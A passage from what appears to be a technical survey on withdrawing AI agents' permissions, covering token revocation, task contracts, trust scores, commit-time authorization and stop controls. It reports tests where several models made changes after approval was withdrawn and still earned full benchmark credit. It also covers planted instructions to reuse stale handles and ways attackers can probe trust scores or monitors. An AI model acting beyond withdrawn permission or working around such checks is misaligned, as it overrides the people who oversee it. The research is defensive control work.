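$$Q_1 \cap Q_2 \cap \dots \cap Q_n.$$

This resembles the formula for a macaroon, but the owner of a link can shrink $Q_i$ at any time, whereas a macaroon's restrictions are fixed once its holder passes it on. If the owner empties $Q_i$, everyone beyond that link loses access through it, and those before it are unaffected.

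A program may also receive the same access from two people. Redell argued that when one of them withdraws it, the other's grant should survive. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system for agents that follows this rule. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is valid. This is sensible in a company where several teams use one agent, but it could surprise a householder who withdraws an agent's access to the door, since the agent can still open it if a partner separately granted the same access.

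The main drawback is that every use has to pass through the chain. Redell feared that this would be too slow for something as frequent as reading memory, and noted that a badly built chain could loop back on itself and never end. He therefore wanted revocation built into the base of the operating system. Miller and colleagues report that two later systems, KeyKOS and EROS, avoided most of the delay by storing where each chain led. An extra step through a home hub takes very little time compared with a language model's reply, so for agents speed matters less than whether the forwarder is the only route to the door. If the agent also has a token from the lock maker, it can still open the door after the forwarder is switched off.

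### The claim that capabilities are irrevocable

Many researchers nevertheless believed that capabilities rule out revocation. Miller and colleagues call this the Irrevocability Myth and quote a 2001 paper in which Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that delegating an unforgeable reference is trivial "and revocation is infeasible". The argument's premises are that only the holder can remove a capability and that a capability alone is enough to give access.

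Miller and colleagues accept both premises but reject the conclusion. After the householder switches off the forwarder, the agent still has its capability and can still reach the forwarder, but it can no longer use it to reach the door. When Chander and colleagues called revocation infeasible, this method was 27 years old, and the designers of a system called CAP-III had already built it.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* suggests why earlier analyses seemed to prove that capabilities cannot be revoked. Those analyses assumed that the only way to control access is to change who holds a reference to what. They left out the behaviour of programs that sit between the holder and the resource, such as a forwarder that stops forwarding requests.

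The claim is true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, as Miller and colleagues concede. Their example is SPKI, a scheme in which the right to use a resource is a signed certificate. The holder can copy the certificate for anyone, and the resource accepts it directly, so there is no intermediary to switch off. They had not heard of anyone putting a forwarder in front of such certificates and weren't sure it would be practical. In a 2015 mailing-list post, the security researcher Peter Gutmann complained more broadly that Miller and colleagues had picked their examples carefully and proposed theoretical solutions that might not work in practice.

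His complaint is hard to sustain against operating systems that people have built and run. It is stronger for agents, because their OAuth tokens and macaroons are much closer to SPKI certificates than to references inside an operating system. But a designer can add the missing intermediary. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion (Karp and Miller, 2026), Alan Karp observes that any capability system can use such intermediaries, including one based on OAuth tokens. A home hub that follows the Model Context Protocol is already such an intermediary, because it needs its own token for the lock maker. The householder can therefore cut off the agent at the hub without any action by the lock maker.

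### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

If the agent sends its token straight to the lock service, the service has to find out when the token is no longer valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of token. A self-contained token carries everything the service needs, so the service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting another server. The other kind is only a reference to a record at the authorization server, and the service has to look up that record each time it receives the token.

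**Expiry.** With a self-contained token and no other arrangement, withdrawal takes effect when the token expires. If the token lasts for a time $L$ and the householder withdraws it when it is $a$ old, it keeps working for

$$D = L - a.$$

A 15-minute token can keep working for up to 15 minutes after its permission is withdrawn, and for 7.5 minutes on average if withdrawal is equally likely at any moment during those 15 minutes.

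OAuth often pairs a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token, which the harness exchanges for new access tokens. The standard requires authorization servers that offer revocation to support it for refresh tokens, but only recommends supporting it for access tokens. A householder who presses "disconnect" may therefore stop all renewals, but the agent may still be able to open the door for several minutes, until its current access token expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn operators to allow for this delay.

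**Revocation lists.** The issuer can publish a list of the tokens it has withdrawn, and each service can download the list at regular intervals. If the interval is $r$ and the list takes a time $d$ to arrive, a withdrawn token works for at most

$$D = \min(L - a,\; r + d).$$

If a service downloads the list of withdrawn tokens every minute, a withdrawn token can keep working for about a minute. The list only needs to include withdrawn tokens that haven't expired, so short token lifetimes keep it short. If a download fails, the service can keep using the old list, in which case a withdrawn token may work until it expires, or it can refuse every token until a new list arrives.

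**Live checks.** The service can instead ask the issuer about every token it receives. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this, in which the issuer's reply indicates whether the token is still active and what it allows. Withdrawal then takes effect in roughly the time a message takes to reach the issuer and return, usually a fraction of a second. But the lock can't verify anyone's token when it can't reach the issuer, for example because the internet connection has failed. A service can reuse each reply to save time and traffic, but if it does so for a minute, a withdrawn token may keep working for up to a minute.

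Suppose the courier token is valid from 14:00 to 14:15 and the householder withdraws it at 14:01:

| How the lock service checks the token | When the token stops working | If the service can't reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time only | 14:15 | The token works until 14:15 |
| List refreshed every minute | By about 14:02 | The service uses an old list or refuses all tokens |
| Live check at each use | Almost immediately | The service refuses all tokens or accepts them unchecked |

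Shorter lifetimes make withdrawal quicker without a live check, but they bring back much of the same dependence on the issuer. An agent with 15-minute tokens needs four an hour, and one with 30-second tokens needs 120. If the issuer goes down, the agent can work only until its current token expires. With expiry alone, $L$ is both the longest a withdrawn token can keep working and the longest issuer outage a legitimate agent can work through, so reducing one reduces the other. Expiry also depends on the lock's clock. If the clock is five minutes slow, the courier token works until 14:20.

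A live check doesn't make withdrawal immediate everywhere either. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a revocation may reach some of an issuer's servers later than others. The check also can't stop a request that has already passed it.

All these delays start when somebody decides to withdraw the token, and that decision may come very late. In the Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first use of the stolen tokens and their revocation, a delay so long that it hardly matters whether revocation itself takes a second or 15 minutes. It is therefore useful to end access when the work is done, even if nobody suspects misuse.

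### Access that ends with the subtask

An agent often needs a resource for one part of a job but keeps access to it until the whole job ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws such access when the subtask ends.

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract that lists the files and commands the agent has from the beginning, the further access it may request, the events that end that access, and anything that is always forbidden. When PORTICO grants a request, it gives the agent a handle, an opaque reference tied to one task, one grant, one resource and one kind of operation. PORTICO keeps the record for each handle itself and checks it every time the agent uses the handle, so it can revoke the handle.

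In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting that affects two files of a program:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, "api.py", and to its tests.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging the software. PORTICO refuses, because nothing in the contract allows it.
3. It requests access to the second file, "serialization.py". The contract lists this as access the agent may request, so PORTICO creates handles for it, which the agent can use from its next turn. The request itself doesn't open the file.
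4. The agent reads the file with one handle and edits it with another.
5. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. This closes the grant, and PORTICO removes the handles from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses it as stale.

Closing the grant prevents the agent from reading or editing the file again, but the model's context still includes the file's name and whatever the agent read from it. If that included a password, the agent still has it.

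Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never closed a grant. Both started with the same access and made the same grants at the same turns. Each system completed the task within the contract in all ten of its runs. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other system allowed it every time.

A second test checked whether stale access could also cause changes. In six cases, a script obtained permission to write to a file, used it once, and tried to write again after the grant had closed. PORTICO allowed none of the six forbidden writes, while the other system allowed all six. The results were the same when a model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle. These six cases covered changes to files, changes to the version-control system, and connections to outside computers.

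These results confirm that PORTICO's closing mechanism works, but a system that never closes a grant is bound to accept an old handle. Santos-Grueiro describes the six-write test as a check that the protocol behaves as specified, and doesn't present the follow-ups as estimates of how often an attack would succeed. The tests are also small and mostly use projects built for the purpose. On 14 tasks from real Python projects, all six setups, including one with unrestricted access, finished every task without a forbidden effect. These runs show that PORTICO can handle real projects, but they don't show how often lingering access causes harm in them.

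Closing access early can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In a further set of 42 runs on the real projects, the agent completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed access too soon or provided no way to regain it, and in other cases the agent didn't request it again. Losing about a quarter of the tasks is a large loss, although better contracts would presumably recover some of them. In the household, a contract might end access after the door has opened once, so a courier who goes back to the van for a second parcel would find the door locked.

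Much therefore depends on the contract, because PORTICO enforces it even when it allows too much. In the main tests, the same contract set the rules and defined what counted as a violation, so the absence of violations shows that PORTICO enforced the contract, not that the contract was right. The tests of stale access were stricter, because they used separate answer files that PORTICO couldn't read. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

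It is less clear whether hiding expired options from the model has any benefit beyond that of refusing them. In one set of 20 runs, agents made 67 forbidden proposals with PORTICO and 84 with a version that showed them more options but enforced the same rules. In another test, they made more with PORTICO, 48 against 39. Neither version carried out any of the forbidden proposals.

### Withdrawal after suspicious behaviour

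A contract can end access when the expected work is finished, but an agent may start to misbehave halfway through. AgentCap, the system that issues a token for each call, responds to this with a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1 for each agent. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao define it, a normal outcome moves the score a little towards 1, and an anomaly reduces it by a fixed proportion:

$$t' = t + r(1 - t) \quad \text{(normal)}, \qquad t' = t(1 - d) \quad \text{(anomaly)}.$$

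Here $r$ is the recovery rate, by default 0.01, and $d$ is the decay rate, by default 0.3. An agent starts at 0.8, so three anomalies in a row give

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.560, \qquad 0.560 \times 0.7 = 0.392, \qquad 0.392 \times 0.7 \approx 0.274.$$

After the second anomaly, the agent loses its write permissions. After the third, AgentCap revokes all its permissions and isolates it. This doesn't require anyone to notice the problem, and it happens within a few calls instead of days.

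An executed call counts as an anomaly if the surrounding system labels it anomalous. Any call that AgentCap refuses also counts, even if it is legitimate. This is a weakness because a clumsy agent can lose its permissions without any attack.

Recovery is slow. After $n$ normal outcomes, a score that started at $t_0$ has risen to

$$t_n = 1 - (1 - t_0) \times 0.99^n.$$

The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and an agent starts at 0.8. A single anomaly lowers the score to 0.560, and the agent then needs 79 consecutive normal outcomes to return to 0.8. One mistaken refusal in the morning could stop a household agent from paying bills for the rest of the day. An isolated agent can't raise its score through normal outcomes because AgentCap issues it no tokens, so somebody has to decide when to release it.

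Faster recovery would help agents that make honest mistakes, but it would also help a patient attacker. Even at the default rate, an agent can make one forbidden attempt after every 21 normal actions without its score ever falling below 0.3, the level at which the sample policy isolates it. The agent's score still drops enough after each attempt that it loses its write permissions, so the attacker would mainly gain the chance to keep probing the rules.

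Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, rates and thresholds. AgentCap isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies and never blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one, so the result is very weak evidence about false alarms. Measuring those would take long runs of ordinary work in which the agent makes ordinary mistakes.

An attacker can also cause a withdrawal of permissions on purpose. A calendar entry that leads the household agent to propose three forbidden payments would get the agent isolated. No money would leave the account, but the agent could no longer let in the courier or set the heating. This is usually better than a theft, but anyone who can send the householder an invitation may be able to switch off the agent.

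### Who may withdraw a permission

The power to withdraw a permission therefore needs limits too. PORTICO closes a grant when tests it ran itself have passed, when the software that manages the task reports that a stage is over, or when an authenticated person revokes the grant. It ignores the model's own claim that a subtask is complete, because otherwise a planted message could end the agent's access in the middle of its work. If such a claim were the only way to close a grant, a hijacked agent could keep its access by never making one. The model can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because renewal requires a new event from one of the trusted sources.

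In the OAuth standard, a program that asks the authorization server to revoke a token must identify itself, and the server checks that the token belongs to that program. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that an attacker who guessed both a program's credentials and one of its tokens could revoke the token, forcing the user to approve the program again, but could do far more damage by using it. The user and the authorization server can also withdraw access without the program's involvement, which is essential when the program itself cannot be trusted.

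*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would extend this power to outside parties, such as a company's security-incident tool or login provider. They could ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. This is useful after a break-in, when nobody knows which tokens the intruders took. But it also disconnects every program the user has approved at that service, and anyone who gained control of the incident tool could lock people out of their accounts.

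Redell's chains suggest a narrower rule for everyday use, under which people can withdraw only the permissions they have passed on. The lodger could cut off a helper they had let in, but not the householder's agent. A household might reasonably make one exception and let anyone who lives there suspend the agent's access to the front door, but let only the householder restore it. A mistaken suspension would leave a courier waiting outside, but restoring access by mistake could let in a stranger.

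## Actions still pending when permission is withdrawn

A coding agent prepares a new version of a company's program, and the release manager approves its publication. An hour later the manager withdraws the approval, but the agent has already read it and doesn't check again. The agent sends the release request, the release service confirms that the program is the one the manager approved, and the new version goes live. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a deployment like this to show that an agent can complete its task correctly and still act without permission.

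Programmers call the gap between checking a condition and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, an old source of security holes. For example, after a program confirms that a user has the right to change a file, somebody may replace the file with a link to a different one before the program opens it. An agent can make the gap much longer, because the model may plan, call other tools or brief a helper between reading an approval and acting on it.

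Checking that the file is unchanged confirms that it is the program the manager approved, but can't show whether the manager has since withdrawn approval. The release service compares the program's version number or hash with the approved one, and withdrawing the approval changes neither, because the approval and the file are separate records, often with separate owners.

Checking the approval again just before the release shortens the gap but does not eliminate it. In tests with one service for approvals and another for support tickets, Santos-Grueiro found that such a check stopped changes whose approval had already ended, but missed every approval that ended between the check and the change. The final check therefore has to be part of the change itself. A service that stores both approvals and tickets can lock the relevant records, confirm the approval, make the change and unlock the records,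 so that a withdrawal takes effect either before the whole sequence or after it. This sequence contains the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still prevent an action from taking effect.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. A justification can have five parts:

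- a grant that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a file, which must still be true
- any steps that had to come first, such as a second reviewer's decision, which must be complete
- a match between the approved action and the requested one, including the target and the content
- a route to the action that is still open, so that a cancelled branch of the work can't carry it out

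Every policy must require the grant and the match. Whoever writes the policy decides which of the other parts a given action needs.

The parts often come from different systems. An approval service knows which grants are live, for instance, while a ticket service knows which version of a ticket is current. It is tempting to check that each part is valid somewhere, but this can allow an action that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro gives an example:

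1. A reviewer approves a change to a support ticket while the ticket is at version 7. This is approval 3.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. A reviewer issues approval 4 for the same change to version 8, then revokes it.
4. The agent submits the change. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

| | Still live? | Given for the current version of the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
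| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A monitor that looks for one "yes" in each column finds both and allows the change. But neither approval has a "yes" in both columns, so no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. If $\mathrm{ok}(J, s)$ means that part $s$ of justification $J$ is valid, the faulty check is

$$\forall s\ \exists J:\ \mathrm{ok}(J, s),$$

which requires only that each part be valid in some justification. Commit-time authorization requires

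$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \mathrm{ok}(J, s),$$

so a single justification must have every part valid.

Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called CommitGate to apply this rule. It requires every signed fact to name the justification it belongs to, and rejects approvals that mix facts from different justifications. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check, CommitGate accepted the mixed approval. The error appeared only in constructed cases, so it is a reason to design monitors carefully but not evidence that deployed products make this mistake.

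As in Redell's scheme, withdrawing one approval leaves any independent one in force.

An agent can also invalidate an approval through its own work. In one test with LangChain, all five models grouped two changes to a ticket, and the reviewer's approval applied to version 7 of that ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which ended the approval for the second. LangChain alone made both changes every time, while LangChain with the added protection refused the second every time. A reviewer who approved the changes together might have wanted both, so the refusal may be stricter than intended. Because the policy tied approval to the whole ticket, it also refused changes after somebody had edited a field the agent hadn't read.

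### Approvals that never covered the action

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults that the makers of three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In another case, approval to run something on one machine also worked on a different machine.

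In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the product ran the new contents under the old approval.

Closing the gap between check and use would have prevented at most five of the 17 faults. Preventing the rest would have required a more exact record of what the user had approved. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro selected only cases in which an approval failed to cover the effect, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common either fault is across products.

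### Whether agents notice

Services might not need such strict checks if agents reliably noticed that a permission had ended. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models and 18 tasks that each led to a lasting change in a local service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, a script withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent was given no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status.

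The table shows the runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorized change. The service had no protection.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

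Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The refusals varied by task, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

The first column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 planned runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so the agent could not finish the task without breaking the rule. In the other 14, ordinary reading would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

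Notices worked well for the three stronger models but less well for Qwen, partly because Qwen often sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

Telling an agent when its permission ends is useful because the agent can stop wasting effort and look for an allowed alternative. But the notice may arrive after the agent has sent its last request, so the service still has to check whether each request is permitted.

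An agent can get full marks on an ordinary benchmark even if it acts after its permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and they still received full credit because τ-bench's scoring checks only the final state of the database.

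### The OpenHands test

Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, to follow agents through two real bug fixes, from editing the code to publishing it. A release service outside the agent's control kept separate permissions for production (the version customers use) and staging (a place for trial releases). After the agent read the approval for production, the release service withdrew that approval without notice.

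GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 attempted 12 unauthorized releases through a service that checked only whether the code and its target were as expected. All 12 reached production, and all passed their software tests. With CommitGate and a service that checked the permission in the same step as the release, none of the 12 attempts reached production. That service also accepted all 12 production releases whose approval was still valid.

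Those outcomes follow almost directly from the design, since a service that never checks the approval can't refuse a request because the approval was withdrawn. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to staging instead, which they had separate permission to do, and in the other they stopped. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so the result shows that these models can follow a permitted alternative when given one, but not that they would find one on their own. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even when nobody had withdrawn the approval.

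### What the final check costs

CommitGate's approval decision took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same evidence. The whole sequence, including network requests and storage, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent.

The problem is harder when one company keeps the approvals and another controls the resource. The lock maker can prevent changes to its own records while it opens the door, but not to the householder's. CommitGate handles this with a reservation. The approval service confirms the permission and issues a short-lived, single-use credential for one exact action. The lock service uses up the credential in the same step as it unlocks the door.

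A reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the action can take effect at most

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued the reservation. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a withdrawal could come up to 1.002 seconds too late. To make withdrawal immediate, the services would need reservations that the issuer can revoke, or a joint commit step.

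Like short-lived tokens, short reservations can expire before a legitimate user uses them. In one test on a desktop computer, 16 workers shared a single program, and the median wait between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. When each worker had its own program, the wait fell to about 21 milliseconds. In cloud tests where each worker had its own program, more than 95% of 100-millisecond reservations succeeded when the workers were changing different records. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because its change made the record version in the other 15 reservations out of date.

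### Why a stopped agent can still act

So far the agent has sent each request at the moment of acting, but agents also leave jobs waiting in other systems. Suppose that at 13:50 the household agent asks the lock service to unlock the front door at 14:05, and the service accepts and queues the job. At 14:01 the courier firm cancels. The householder cancels the agent's task, ends its process and revokes its token. All three operations report success, but the door may still unlock at 14:05 because the lock service has already accepted the job.

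Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of these steps is enough:

- Cancelling a task often amounts to a request. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other work, both treat cancellation as cooperative, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the underlying work has stopped.
- Ending a process stops one program on one computer. Jobs, timers and messages that it has already sent elsewhere are unaffected.
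- Revoking a token prevents its further use wherever services check it. A queue may have checked the token when it accepted the job and may never check it again.

Deleting everything the agent started would stop the door from opening, but could also stop work that someone else, such as the householder's partner, has separately authorized. That work should continue, but it should not rely on the permission the householder withdrew.

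Zhu and Wang call the original grant from which other permissions and jobs derive a root. They define a state called root-scoped quiescence, in which a withdrawn root can't cause any new action at a listed set of services. Work under other roots can carry on. To establish this state for the courier grant, the system would proceed as follows:

1. The issuer marks the grant as retired and stops creating new permissions from it. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to examine and the messages already sent under the grant.
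2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action under the retired grant. It applies this rule at the commit point, so it also catches jobs that the service accepted earlier.
3. Each service reports which jobs it has closed, which actions it had already committed before the fence, and which jobs now rest on a different, valid permission.
4. A verifier compares the reports and matches every message with exactly one outcome: accepted by a listed service, rejected or expired.

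The matching in step 4 is necessary because local reports can all be true while a job is still in transit. For example, the home hub may report an empty queue just after sending a job, and the lock service may report an empty queue just before receiving it.

When someone withdraws permission for a pending job, the job can switch to another person's permission only if that permission is enough by itself. For example, if either of two partners may approve a delivery and one withdraws approval, the job can continue under the other's current approval once the system has recorded the switch. If the delivery needs both approvals, withdrawing one ends the job.

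### Three possible verdicts

The verifier returns **Quiescent** if every listed service has installed its fence and accounted for everything connected with the retired grant. It returns **Not-Quiescent** if it finds a specific problem, such as an open job or an undelivered message. It returns **Indeterminate** if evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the lock service is offline.

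The third verdict is useful because an interface that offers only "stopped" and "running" makes it easy for its designer to treat silence as success. Zhu and Wang don't count a timeout or a failed enquiry as a positive result, so some agents may never get one. If a service has no fence, offers no way to enquire about its jobs and sets no enforceable expiry time, an outside observer may have no reliable way to tell whether a job is still waiting there.

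Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the scheme with 17 cases on a local system. In the main comparison, a separate program had already scheduled an action when a controller intervened.

| Intervention | Late action accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancel the task and retire the grant | 1 of 1 |
| Cancel the task, retire the grant and install a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also blocked the late action after a restart and when a program that had started before the withdrawal tried to act on an outdated copy of the records. All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

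The tested actions were inert entries in a local file, and names such as "queue" or "credential issuer" stood for kinds of service, not real providers. The comparison still isolates the cause well, because the same scheduled action succeeded without a fence and failed with one. But a household would get this protection only if the lock maker, the hub maker and every other service involved built fences and produced the required reports. The proof that a positive verdict is never false also assumes that the list of services is complete.

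A verdict of Quiescent covers only future actions, so a system could correctly return it while the front door is still open. Zhu and Wang exclude physical consequences, the reversal of actions already committed, and information that somebody has already seen.

### What happens when a person presses stop

Most developers rely on the approval, cancellation and timeout features of an agent framework, the software that runs an agent's steps, rather than building their own way to block pending actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these features prevent actions from taking effect in six widely used open-source frameworks, mostly using small programs that needed no language model.

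Khan found that in all five frameworks that request approval before an action, only the branch of work that needed approval paused. Another action started in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding, and a refusal then came too late to stop it. Khan also found setups in which a cancelled agent's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation, and others in which an action ran a second time when the agent resumed.

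The approval problem arises only if a model proposes the actions together. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce this pattern, and an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. The rate varied widely by model, from 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o to none with a DeepSeek model.

The pattern Khan mainly measured, an action needing approval combined with a harmless lookup, was much rarer on ordinary tasks. In customer-service episodes from τ-bench, Khan examined 71 groups of tool calls that included an action needing approval. None also included a harmless lookup, because the models usually gathered information first and acted afterwards. GPT-4o did put two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 groups. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it proposed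 both at once in all 500 runs.

So developers shouldn't rely on a model's tendency to act in sequence, because a different task can change it. The percentages apply to particular models, several of which are now old, but how the frameworks handle a given pair of actions doesn't depend on which model proposed them.

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool carries it out. It holds actions that are waiting for approval and refuses any that a person has rejected, that have already been carried out or that belong to a cancelled run. With SoundGate, no action ran despite the pause in the same 1,200 runs. In a small test of legitimate work, it released all 20 writes and added about a millisecond to each.

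Like any monitor, SoundGate can't stop actions that bypass it, though the operating system can help by blocking a tool's direct access to the network and files. SoundGate also can't stop an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to the bank.

### Stopping, compensating and recalling

By 14:01 the household agent may have queued the unlocking for 14:05, paid a £12 delivery charge, and sent the courier firm a message giving the alarm code and saying that the family is away until Sunday.

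The lock service can still stop the unlocking if it checks the permission again at 14:05 or has installed a fence. It can do so only until it passes the commit point, regardless of how far the agent has got with its own part of the job.

If an agent's payment to a courier firm has gone through by the time permission is withdrawn, the firm can still refund it. The refund is a form of compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If the payment caused an overdraft fee, the refund doesn't return the fee. Compensation can also cause new damage. An agent that restores yesterday's copy of a customer record will delete any corrections people have made since.

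Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate workflow with its own authorization, so withdrawing all of an agent's permissions also takes away its ability to clean up. Someone else then has to do it, or the agent needs a narrow permission, such as one to cancel its own orders but not place new ones. A company that expects to revoke agents' access in a hurry should decide in advance who will have that permission.

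Once a message has disclosed a house's alarm code and the fact that the house is empty, nobody can recall it. The householder can change the code but can't make the recipient forget that the house is empty. A medical record sent to the wrong address or a trade secret pasted into a public website can't be recalled either. A deletion request may remove one copy, but the sender usually can't verify that no others exist.

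The commit point for data can also come earlier than people expect. An agent that searches the web for "locksmith near 12 Elm Road, family away this week" discloses the address and the family's absence when it sends the search, even if it never uses the results. Santos-Grueiro therefore excludes information already disclosed from the guarantee of commit-time authorization, and notes that a disclosure that happens on sending needs a check at that point. Similarly, as with PORTICO, withdrawing permission to read doesn't clear the model's context.

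Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action stoppable by delaying the step that can't be undone. A mail program can hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a storage service can hide a deleted file for 30 days before erasing it. The delay gives a person time to withdraw permission, but the withdrawal stops the action only if the system checks the permission again when the delay ends. The delay also slows down legitimate work and is no help when the action is urgent.

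An unlocked door is only partly reversible. The householder can lock it again within seconds, but by then somebody may be inside.

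## Permissions over household devices and robots

Permission to read a calendar has much the same effect whenever an agent uses it, but the effect of permission to move a machine depends on what is near the machine at the time. An agent sends the same command to close a garage door whether the doorway is empty or a child is standing in it, although closing the door is harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second.

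A permission over a device therefore has to state more than who may use it and for which operation. Depending on the device, it may also need to state:

- where the action may happen, such as at one door or in two rooms
- when it may begin and how long its effect may last, since a door that opens at 14:14 can stay unlocked all night
- the highest speed and force
- the distance the machine must keep from people
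- the state the device must be in beforehand, such as a closed door or an empty gripper

A monitor can check some of these limits by reading the command. If the agent proposes heating the house to 35 degrees, the temperature is in the command's arguments. To check a robot's distance from the nearest person, the monitor needs data from a sensor. If a camera misses a crouching child, the monitor will allow the robot to move.

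### The courier permission in full

Until now the courier permission has named a door, an operation and a quarter of an hour. For a real lock, the householder would need something closer to this:

```
Holder:         household agent; may not pass this on
Device:         front-door lock
Operation:      unlock, once
Time:           7 October 2026, 14:00 to 14:15
Before use:     doorbell rang in the last 2 minutes
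                door is shut and bolted
                lock reported its state in the last 5 seconds
Afterwards:     bolt the door once it shuts
                alert the householder if it is open after 2 minutes
Never:          create entry codes or turn off automatic locking
Withdrawal:     any resident, until the bolt moves
No connection:  stay bolted from outside, always open from inside
Record:         request, time, state of the lock before and after
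```

The doorbell condition stops a hijacked agent from unlocking the door when nobody is there, but it doesn't identify the courier, since anyone can ring a bell. The line about entry codes is important because if the agent could create a code at 14:05, the 15-minute permission would in effect be permanent. Whoever received the code could come back the following week.

Limits on speed and force are missing because the bolt moves only a short way inside the edge of the door. A motorized gate would need both.

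### A robot's permission

Developers often assemble a robot's software from modules that different people wrote. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each module come with a contract that other software can check. ECM stands for "embodied capability module", where "capability" means a skill such as grasping or navigation. The contract has six parts: the module's inputs and outputs, the conditions it assumes, the resources it needs, its permissions, how it recovers from failure, and which versions it works with.

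Qin and colleagues trace the permissions part back to the capability systems in Levy's book, and add physical and operational rights that those systems lacked. The table applies their five kinds of permission to an invented job, in which a household robot carries the courier's parcel from the hall to the kitchen.

| Kind of permission | What it covers | For carrying the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Zones, distance from people, force | Hall and kitchen; at least 0.5 m from people; grip of up to 20 newtons |
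| Data | Sensors, maps, object databases, user data | Floor map and depth camera |
| Network | Cloud services, models, outside interfaces | None |
| Operational | Irreversible actions, high force, safety-critical manoeuvres | None |
| Audit | Logging, traceability, review | Log every movement |

The householder would also want a speed limit, such as 0.5 m/s, and an end time, such as 14:30. Qin and colleagues list neither among their physical permissions. The contract covers the robot's present state separately, under the conditions the module assumes. For example, their sample navigation module may start only if the robot's confidence in its estimated position is at least 0.90. This condition supports the zone limit, because a robot with a wrong estimate could enter the bedroom while its software showed it in the hall.

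Physical limits need careful wording. The sample contract for a grasping module contains the entry "human_prox: 0.5m", which could mean that the robot must stay at least half a metre from people. But in one of the paper's scenarios, a similar permission authorizes a robot to work within half a metre of a person.

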